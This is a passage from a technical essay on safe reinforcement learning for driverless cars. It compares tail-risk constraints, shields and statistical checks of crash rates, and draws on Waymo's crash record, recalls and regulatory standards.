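With ℓ = 0.5, this gives 4% for the policy with serious crashes and 0.4% for the one with scrapes. The true figures are 1% and 0, so the inequality is cautious but ranks the policies correctly. Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with a limit that let 2% of runs exceed a set cost. The table shows the share of runs that did so, followed by the average reward, over the second half of training:

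| Task | CPO | CVaR-CPO | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot with a limited battery | 3.0%, reward 203 | 3.8%, reward 123 | 0.2%, reward 81 |
| Point robot avoiding hazards | 6.0%, reward 12.1 | 1.5%, reward 6.4 | 1.1%, reward 4.0 |
| Crossing an icy lake | 4.1%, reward 0.96 | 2.0%, reward 0.93 | 1.6%, reward 0.67 |

In this comparison, CPO limited the probability of a violation, and CVaR-CPO limited the average cost of the worst 2% of runs. Of the three methods, only Canary had an average violation rate clearly below 2% in every task, but it also earned the least reward.

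Part of Canary's advantage comes from estimating the mean and variance of cost, which lets it learn from every drive with some cost. An algorithm that learns only from violations gets a noisy signal when violations are rare. Canary's method helps the ant, which uses battery power at every step. It would not help a car whose only cost is a collision, because nearly all of its drives have no cost. Such a car would also need a cost for near misses.

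The worst runs can also far exceed the cost limit in tasks that resemble driving. Tetteh and Fleming trained robots with five standard algorithms, including CPO and PPO-Lag, across three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. Costs in the worst 10% of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. CPO, which they tested on only one task, had a mean cost of 19, within the limit, but its worst 10% of runs averaged 139, and it earned little reward.

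Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs on two of the navigation tasks. As the penalty on cost grew, reward fell towards zero while the tail stayed far above the limit. In tasks where robots had to run or hop below a speed limit, several methods brought the tail within the limit and kept a high reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can do both only if the robot can often complete a run that is safe and successful. They caution that all their successes came from running and hopping and all their failures from navigation, so something else about the tasks could explain the difference.

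### Tail limits when traffic changes

A tail limit protects against some changes in traffic. Suppose no type of drive is more than ten times as frequent on the road as in training. In the worst case, the road would have only the worst 10% of drives from training, whose average cost is the CVaR. If the CVaR is at most d in training, the expected cost on the road is therefore also at most d, with no margin.

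In the merging example, this bound is much tighter than the 2,700 that ADV-0's Theorem B.8 gave for the same change. The share of drivers who refuse to make room rises from 10% to 20%, so no type of drive becomes more than twice as frequent, and the bound is the average cost of the worst half of training drives. With a crash rate of 1% in training, that average is 0.02, which equals the crash rate on the road.

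The argument requires a limit on how much more frequent any drive can become than in training, and that limit grows quickly with the length of the drive. If each step can be 5% more likely than in training, a drive of 90 steps can be 81 times as likely. An event that never occurs in training, such as the van reversing along the hard shoulder, violates the assumption.

On the road, it is harder to keep the average cost of the worst drives within a limit than to keep the expected cost within one. In the earlier example where the van causes a crash in 1% of drives, the expected cost rises only from 0 to 0.01, but the average cost of the worst 1% of drives rises from 0 to 1. In general, the scenario-level margin for the worst 1% is 100 times the margin for expected cost.

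The training guarantees for TRC and Canary, like CPO's, compare two policies in the same traffic, so they do not address any of this. Canary's guarantee also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². Tangri and Calliess ran their experiments without discounting (γ = 1), which makes that factor infinite, so their theorem puts no finite limit on the violations there.

### One dangerous junction

Suppose one merge in 1,000 takes place on a slip road that joins the motorway just after a blind bend, and the car crashes in half of those merges. These crashes add 0.0005 to the policy's expected cost, a twentieth of the limit. A commuter who used that slip road every working day would probably crash within the first week.

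For driving, researchers often recommend state-wise constraints, which limit the cost at every moment instead of the total. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that a separate constraint for every transition would take too much computation, so their algorithm, SCPO, limits the highest cost reached during a drive. It adds the highest cost so far to the state and counts only the amount by which each new cost exceeds it. If four steps cost 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the increments are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.1, which add up to the maximum of 0.6. Because the maximum is now a sum, SCPO can use the same kind of trust-region update as CPO.

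The maximum cost at any step can distinguish between drives with the same total cost. Suppose the cost at each step runs from 0, when the car keeps a safe distance, to 1 on contact. A drive with 50 steps at a cost of 0.02 and a drive with one step of contact both have a total cost of 1, but their maximum costs are 0.02 and 1.

However, SCPO limits the expected maximum, which is still an average over drives. If a collision costs 1 and ends the drive, the maximum and the undiscounted total are equal, and the blind bend again contributes 0.0005. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, 2024) aims for the stronger guarantee that the car meets the constraint with high probability. Even a probability of 99.9% over all drives would still allow the crashes at the bend, which occur in 0.05% of drives. Zhao considers an absolute guarantee intractable for an algorithm without a model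 of the dynamics.

*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to simulated cars in MetaDrive. The method limits expected cost as usual, and also uses a second neural network to check whether the next few steps avoid danger. It enforces both conditions with Lagrangian penalties, so the car can still enter dangerous states while the penalties adjust, or wherever the second network is wrong.

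Engineers can address the blind bend more simply by setting a separate limit for each type of junction, which CPO's formulation allows. This also helps when the mix of junctions changes, which the bounds for changed dynamics do not cover. If the car's crash rate is at most 1% at every type of junction, it is at most 1% for any mix of them. But engineers must know which types to list, and they need enough practice drives at each. The largest batches in the 2017 CPO experiments would hold about 1,100 merges of 90 steps, and on average only one would be at the bend. Engineers can include more merges at the bend if they train the car in a simulator.

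### Hazards that the cost leaves out

If only collisions have a cost, a car that stops in front of an ambulance and stays there incurs no cost, so limiting the tail of the cost distribution or the cost at every moment makes no difference. The car may learn to stop whenever traffic is confusing, since a stationary car rarely hits anything. A car that cuts in and forces a lorry into another vehicle also incurs no cost unless it is hit itself.

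Engineers can add a cost for blocking emergency vehicles, with its own limit. This works only for hazards they think of, and the simulator must include ambulances for the car to learn from. On a real road the car must also recognise the ambulance, whereas a simulator can label it correctly every time.

### How a robust shield works

A shield is a program that checks each action before the car carries it out and blocks any that would break a safety condition. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) constructs a shield for dynamics that engineers know only approximately. Engineers state the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, and set the largest acceptable probability of breaking it.

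The rule can cover more than collisions, as long as any violation shows up within a finite time. For example, it can forbid the car from staying in front of an ambulance for more than five seconds, but it can't just require the car to let the ambulance pass eventually, because no finite recording can prove that the car would never have moved.

The shield works in three steps:

1. Engineers sample what happens after each action in each state. From the counts they calculate an interval that very probably contains the true probability of each next state. These intervals form an uncertainty set, as in the robust methods described earlier.
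2. A program works backwards from the violations to find β(s), the probability of a violation from state s if the car acts as safely as it can and traffic is as bad as the intervals allow. In a crash state, β is 1. Elsewhere it is the smallest value, over the car's actions, of the worst-case average of β in the next state.
3. During the drive, the shield keeps track of a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation that it may still allow. Each possible next state receives a new budget of at least β. The shield permits a choice of action only if the worst-case average of the new budgets is no higher than the present one.

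Suppose a car has a crash-risk budget of 1% for a merge, and engineers have observed 100 merges, in ten of which the other driver refused to make room. The standard 95% interval for the refusal rate runs from about 5% to 17.6%. If one refusal in ten leads to a crash, entering the gap has a worst-case crash probability of 1.76%, which is too high for the car to enter every time. It can stay within the budget by entering with a probability of 57% and otherwise taking another route, because 0.57 × 1.76% ≈ 1%. It could also enter less often and keep part of the budget for the next gap.

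The probability of a crash cannot exceed the initial budget of 1%, whatever actions the policy proposes, because the average budget never rises during a drive and the budget in a crash state is 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, a shield with an exact β allows every policy that is safe for all dynamics in the set.

With more data, the intervals shrink and the shield lets the car enter more often. If drivers refused in 1,000 of 10,000 observed merges, the upper end of the interval would be about 10.6%, and the car could enter 94% of the time.

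Having more samples is an advantage only if they come from the traffic in which the car will drive. Suppose engineers collect the samples in a simulator where 10% of drivers refuse, but 20% of real drivers refuse. The shield built from 100 samples then allows a crash rate of 1.1% on the road, slightly over the limit. The one built from 10,000 samples allows 1.9%, because its interval is narrower and centred on the wrong value.

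Events missing from the data are also a problem, because no number of samples can prove that an event is impossible. The shield therefore requires either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. Using a minimum probability to rule out unseen transitions takes an enormous number of samples for a car. A model with 1,000 states and five actions would have up to five million transitions, and 95% confidence in all of them together would require an error probability of about 10⁻⁸ for each. If the minimum probability were one in a million, ruling out unseen transitions would take at least 19 million samples for every combination of state and action.

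Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and the game Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. Whenever they could build a robust shield, it met the required safety level, and the reward approached that of a shield with perfect knowledge as the data increased. Shields that used only the best estimate of each probability, without an interval, often fell short of the required level when data were limited. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples made the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the required level.

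These results support the theory, but they come from small problems in which the samples and the tests used the same dynamics. The experiments also measured safety over only 15 runs for each trained policy, far too few to check a crash limit suitable for roads.

### A shield that adapts to new conditions

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) deals with changed dynamics directly. Its shield estimates properties such as friction and mass from the robot's recent movements and uses them to predict the next state. When the robot comes near a hazard, the policy proposes several actions. The shield predicts the distance to the hazard after each one, subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors, and picks at random from the best of the actions that still look safe. If no action looks safe, it picks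 the one with the highest score.

The researchers trained simulated point and car robots with friction, mass and other properties at 0.3 to 1.7 times normal. They then tested the robots outside that range, from 0.15 to 2.5 times normal, with more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training method that also discourages risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six other algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true values of the hidden properties. The shield made runs 5% to 45% slower to compute.

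The guarantee is much weaker than these results. The experiments set the rate at which predictions may fall outside the margin to 2%. At that rate, even if a safe action is always available, the theorem allows a violation in up to 2% of steps, or up to one every five seconds on average at ten steps a second. The theorem also assumes that the margin remains accurate in the new conditions. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if people trust the guarantee where its assumptions fail, and recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection.

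### What a shield can hide

Many runtime monitors hand control to a simpler backup system instead of choosing among the policy's actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that this requires a trusted backup and a condition for switching to it, because an alarm alone does not make the car safe. The monitor can also fail together with the policy. If both use the same camera and spray hides a lorry, the policy may pull out and the monitor will not detect the danger.

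A backup that always brakes creates other dangers. It might stop the car in front of an ambulance, or at the end of a slip road with fast traffic behind.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) object in *SAFEADAPT* that a shield does not certify the policy itself, and may hide the fact that a policy has lost its safe behaviour after further training. They instead certify a range of neural network weights within which every policy avoids a list of unsafe actions in the original task, but they have demonstrated this only in grid worlds.

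Engineers can test how much a policy depends on its safety filter by switching the filter off in simulation. *SAFTER* (2026) reports such a test for robots trained together with a filter that checks whether a backup could still bring them to safety. On the maps used for training, the robots succeeded in 99.7% of runs with the filter and 95.1% without it, so the policy had evidently learned most of the safe behaviour itself. If they had succeeded in only 40% of runs without the filter, about three in five of the successes would have depended on it.

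### The case for limiting the average

Engineers can correct most of these faults and still use expected cost. They can drop the discount, grade crashes by severity, add costs for other hazards and set separate limits for different junctions. The objection that expected cost treats one serious crash like ten scrapes is partly about the costs assigned to them. If a cost of 1 stands for ten times as much harm as a cost of 0.1, the two policies do the same total harm across a large fleet. Someone who thinks the serious crash is worse than that can give it a higher cost.

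Averages are also easier to measure and train on. Every drive contributes to an average, whereas an estimate for the worst 1% of drives uses only one in 100. Expected cost is a sum over steps, so CPO can estimate how a single action changes it. To get such a sum, Canary has to include the cost so far in the state, and SCPO has to include the highest cost so far.

No car can drive in traffic without some risk. If the limit were zero, the shield in the merging example would never let the car enter a gap, because some drivers refuse to yield and this sometimes leads to a crash. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept, and a stated limit keeps that decision visible, as Ramirez and colleagues argue.

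These are good reasons to keep expected cost as the basic measure of harm across a fleet. They are weaker for the individual passenger, whose usual route may include the blind bend. A shield can add protection against dangers engineers can model, but it cannot make up for a simulator that misrepresents other drivers.

### Guarantees in published driving systems

Formal guarantees of any kind are rare in published work on end-to-end driving, in which a learned system turns sensor data into a planned path or steering commands. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 papers, benchmarks and other resources and concluded that most public papers report better test results instead of formal guarantees, and that formal verification is much less developed than testing. Common safety measures include penalties for collisions during training,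 emergency braking and filters that reject paths outside the drivable area.

Guan and colleagues expect practical systems to need a runtime layer that checks the learned planner, and they see where to place that layer as the key open question. A check applied after planning may prevent a collision, but it does not improve the planner. Including the check in training can improve the planner, but may make the combined system harder to certify. They also ask researchers to report what triggers the safety layer, how often it intervenes and how it affects progress and comfort. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a good result comes from the learned planner or the safety layer.

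The survey leaves out commercial systems whose developers publish too little technical detail for a comparison. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that public research may therefore under-represent companies' safety validation and fleet monitoring.

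## Can the assumptions be checked on real roads?

A certificate for changed traffic depends on four assumptions. The policy's expected cost must be at most d in training, real traffic must be close to the traffic prior, the simulator's physics and sensors must be accurate, and other drivers must not change their behaviour in response to the car. Engineers can check the first assumption using only computing time. To check the other three, they need data from outside the simulator, where the events that matter most are rare.

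### How many clean drives show a low crash rate?

Suppose each merge independently has the same probability p of a collision. The chance of n merges without a collision is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n collision-free merges, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The 3 rises to 4.7 after one collision, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

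Showing a rate below one in a million requires three million clean merges, which is feasible in a simulator. The two-GPU machine in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* ran about 170,000 steps an hour while also training the policy and the traffic generator. At that speed, three million nine-second drives would take 1,600 hours, or a little under ten weeks.

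The drives have to be independent, so repeating the same scenes doesn't help much. ADV-0's tests used 100 scenes. Even if the policy drove each one 30,000 times without a collision, the tests could have missed a layout that always makes it crash. If one real scene in 50 has such a layout, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 does. When bounding the share of such scenes, n is the number of scenes, 100, so the bound is 3%.

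Engineers must also choose the policy before the test. If they test 20 policies, each with a true crash rate of exactly 3/n, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes its test without a collision. Retraining and retesting until a policy passes creates the same problem.

A limit such as ADV-0's d = 0.3 allows some violations, so engineers have to estimate the average cost instead of waiting for a run with no violations. For any cost between 0 and B, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound equal to the measured average plus B√(3/(2n)), where n is the number of scenes. With B = 1 and 100 scenes, the added margin is 0.12, so a measured cost of 0.25 would be too high to establish that the true cost is below 0.3. With 10,000 scenes, the margin falls to 0.012.

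### From simulated drives to road miles

Road statistics count miles instead of merges, but the same formula applies. The classic calculation, in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the equivalent figures are lower, at 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

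The human benchmark keeps changing. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), put the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. At that rate, the distance a fleet must drive without a death rises to 294 million miles.

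Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers usually takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below the human one, and 215 billion miles if the rate were 5% below.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that models like RAND's use the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula for zero failures, and it matters little for the 11 billion miles, over which the fleet would have about 99 deaths. It matters much more for a very safe fleet. If the death rate were 80% below that of human drivers, RAND's formula would give about 180 million miles, while an exact calculation would give about 580 million.

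Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, but it had to put the cars into service to do so. The company still considers this too few miles to compare deaths statistically, and it does not report deaths separately.

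### Why rare behaviour is the hardest to model

A certificate requires an upper bound on the distance between real traffic and the traffic prior. ADV-0's theorem has no term for this distance, and ordinary tests of a traffic model do not bound it.

One such test measures how probable the model finds recordings that it did not train on. The KL divergence from real traffic to the prior is the difference between two averages over real drives:

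KL(real‖prior) = E[ ln G_real(Y|X) ] − E[ ln G_prior(Y|X) ]

Engineers can estimate the second average from recordings, but the first depends on the true probabilities of real traffic, which nobody knows. They can therefore use the test to tell which of two models is closer to real traffic, but not how close either one is.

Engineers can also train a program to distinguish recorded traffic from generated traffic. If the program is right 60% of the time on an equal mix, the TV distance is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. If it does no better than chance, a better program might still tell the two apart. The test therefore can't supply the upper bound that the certificate requires, because it only gives a lower bound on the distance.

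Rare behaviour barely affects either result. Suppose a van reverses along the hard shoulder in one real drive out of 10,000, and never in the model. Even a perfect program could use this difference to raise its accuracy by only 0.005 percentage points. A set of 500 recordings has a 95% chance of not including the van, and the probability test would then not detect that the model omits it.

The rule of three partly solves this problem. Engineers can choose a test in advance for whether the prior could have produced a recording, then apply it to n new recordings. If all of them pass, engineers can be 95% confident that at most 3/n of real traffic would fail. ADV-0 searched 500 additional recordings for rare scenes. Even if all 500 had passed such a test, up to 0.6% of real drives could contain behaviour outside the prior. If a collision adds 1 to the cost and ends the drive, those drives could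 add 0.006 to the expected cost.

Reducing this to one in a million would take three million recordings, or 7,500 hours of traffic in nine-second pieces. A company with a large fleet could collect that much, but the check would still miss behaviour that the prior generates too rarely. If drivers cut in sharply once in 100 merges and the prior generates this once in 1,000, every recording passes. Engineers would have to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, and measuring a frequency of one in 1,000 to within about 10% takes some 100,000 merges for each kind of behaviour.

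### What importance sampling and realism tests add

Importance sampling reduces the amount of simulation needed to study rare events. Engineers draw traffic from a generator, G_adv, that often produces dangerous behaviour, and multiply the penalty for each drive by G_prior(Y|X)/G_adv(Y|X) so that the average still estimates the expected penalty under the prior.

Suppose that under the prior, one driver in 10,000 accelerates to shut the car out, and the adversary raises this to one in ten. If the car hits a tenth of these drivers, the crash rate under the prior is one in 100,000. Estimating that rate to within about 10% takes around 100 crashes, which requires about ten million ordinary drives but only about 10,000 adversarial ones. Each adversarial crash is weighted by 1/1,000 because the adversary makes these drivers 1,000 times more common.

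In ADV-0, "importance sampling" refers to selecting damaging trajectories during training. The method does not convert the results back into a crash rate under the prior. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* acknowledges that this is not exact importance sampling from the prior. Engineers could add the conversion, since both networks assign probabilities to trajectories.

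However, the result would depend on the prior, which may not match real traffic. If one real driver in 1,000 refuses to let the car in, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulation cannot reveal the error. The estimate also leaves out any kind of crash that the adversarial generator never produces.

Tests of realism compare simulated driving with recorded driving. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark, does this using measures such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest vehicle. Such comparisons can show that simulated drivers brake too gently or keep too far apart. But a simulator can do well on all these measures and still be wrong about how often a driver speeds up because another car has signalled.

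ADV-0 reports that its adversary's trajectories had a "realism penalty" comparable to those of other methods. This supports the claim that the movements are physically plausible, but it does not show how often real drivers make them.

### Physics and sensors

The simulator's physics is easier to test because engineers can repeat the same manoeuvre on a closed track without involving the public, but the results apply only to the conditions they tested. At 30 metres per second, a car needs about 57 metres to stop on a dry surface with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and about 92 metres if rain lowers the coefficient to 0.5. A simulator that matches the dry track perfectly could be wrong by about 35 metres in the wet.

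To test the sensors, engineers need to know where the surrounding vehicles were, for example from a second instrument on the track. If the car detects 1,000 lorries in a row through heavy spray, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misses at most 0.3% of lorries in that kind of spray. Fog, low sun and a dirty lens each need a separate test. Fleet miles provide no evidence about conditions the fleet never meets. Waymo notes that the cities in its analysis have no appreciable snowfall, so its record can't show how well its cars drive in snow.

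### Drivers who respond to the car

ADV-0's certificate assumes that the other vehicle never responds to the car. Recordings made before a policy's release cannot correct this assumption, because nobody in them was responding to that policy.

ADV-0's tests on rare recorded scenes suggest that assuming other drivers don't react can make a car look safer than it is, even though a real driver could brake to avoid a collision. The shortest time to collision averaged 1.53 seconds when the other vehicles ignored the car, but 0.99 seconds when they followed standard rules for reacting to it. The time also fell for policies trained with the three other methods in this test. Simple driving rules are a poor substitute for people, so the size of the effect may be different on a real road.

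Engineers could measure other drivers' reactions by having the car signal a second earlier in a random half of its merges and comparing how often those drivers make room. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 89%, at the usual 95% confidence level, would require about 15,000 merges of each kind. The result might also change over time, because people who learn that a driverless car always brakes may start cutting in front of it.

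Crash reconstructions focus testing on events too rare to wait for, but they have a similar weakness because researchers have to assume how other drivers would have behaved around a different car. Waymo simulated its software in fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

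### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's record is the largest body of evidence here about driverless cars in real traffic. The following approximate counts are derived from the reductions that Waymo reports over its 271.3 million miles:

| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
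| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most. For injuries, Waymo also adjusts the figures upwards because police never hear about an estimated 32% of human injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the analysis uses crash reports that the law requires, and Waymo publishes the data for others to check. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and it covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison.

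These results do not test the theorems. The published data do not show that Waymo trains its software with constrained policy optimisation, and the cars can request guidance from remote staff in unusual situations. The figures also combine many versions of the software, whereas a certificate applies to one fixed policy. Splitting the miles by version would widen the margins of error because each group would contain fewer crashes.

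Crash risk can vary widely between places. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rates in the two cities are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.56. Its highest rate is in Los Angeles, at 0.86, and human crash rates don't explain why, since they are far lower there than in San Francisco. An engineer who had measured the software only in Phoenix would have underestimated its Los Angeles rate by about a third.

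Rear-end crashes also make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Waymo still has 48% fewer of them than human drivers would, compared with 96% fewer crashes at intersections. This may be because other drivers misjudge how a driverless car will brake, but the figures don't show which vehicle ran into the other.

### Closed lanes and police hand signals

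Waymo's 2026 recalls involved situations that its crash comparison hardly covers. In June it recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to the NHTSA filing cited in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Cars had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

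In November the company issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The filing on closed lanes listed 11 such entries and no final remedy, so the cars were staying off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

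Days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred the cars from the state's freeways. The department's reasons, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, were that three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault.

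A limit on collisions alone would not have caught this fault, because none of these drives involved a collision. ADV-0's certificate would not have reflected the change in conditions either, because its KL divergence compares the paths of other vehicles, while a closed lane changes the map and a police officer's gesture changes the rules. The bounds for changed dynamics assume that the mix of starting situations stays the same, but that mix may not include a road newly blocked by cones.

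### What regulators and safety standards ask for

Most current approaches to approving driverless cars rely on several kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Waymo says its own covers the system, the methods for testing it and the results, judged against criteria set before release. After release, Waymo uses its crash record to check that this process works, not as proof that the cars are safe enough.

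The main standards and rules differ in what they ask for:

- **UL 4600**, a standard for autonomous products, asks for a safety case and lists the topics it should cover, but sets no maximum crash rate.
- **ISO 21448** deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a sensor that cannot see through spray. Developers have to look for dangerous situations, including ones they had not thought of, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.
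- **UN Regulation No. 157** covers automated lane keeping. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.
- **The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024** sets the standard at careful and competent human drivers, which is stricter than the average driver in Waymo's comparison.
- **US federal rules** let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Operators must report crashes to NHTSA and recall vehicles with safety defects, and states such as California can add permits and restrictions.

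None of these requires a proved bound on expected cost, but a safety case could include one. ADV-0's Theorem B.8 would add nothing, since its margin is far above the largest possible cost. The bound for one trajectory per drive could be useful if engineers listed its assumptions as separate claims and gave evidence for each.

For example, suppose the car completes three million independent merges without a collision in traffic sampled from the prior, and three million new recordings contain only behaviour the prior could produce. The first result limits the crash rate in traffic from the prior to one in a million, and the second limits the rate of behaviour the prior could not produce to one in a million, each with 95% confidence. Together they limit the crash rate on the road to two in a million with at least 90% confidence, provided that the prior gives the right frequency to everything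 it can produce, the physics and sensors are accurate, and other drivers do not react to the car.

Those conditions are hard to meet, and the evidence for them would be much weaker than six million clean results suggest. But stating them would give a regulator specific assumptions to question before release and a prediction to test afterwards. If the fleet had ten collisions in its first million merges, the claimed limit of two in a million would almost certainly be wrong, and engineers would have a short list of assumptions to investigate.
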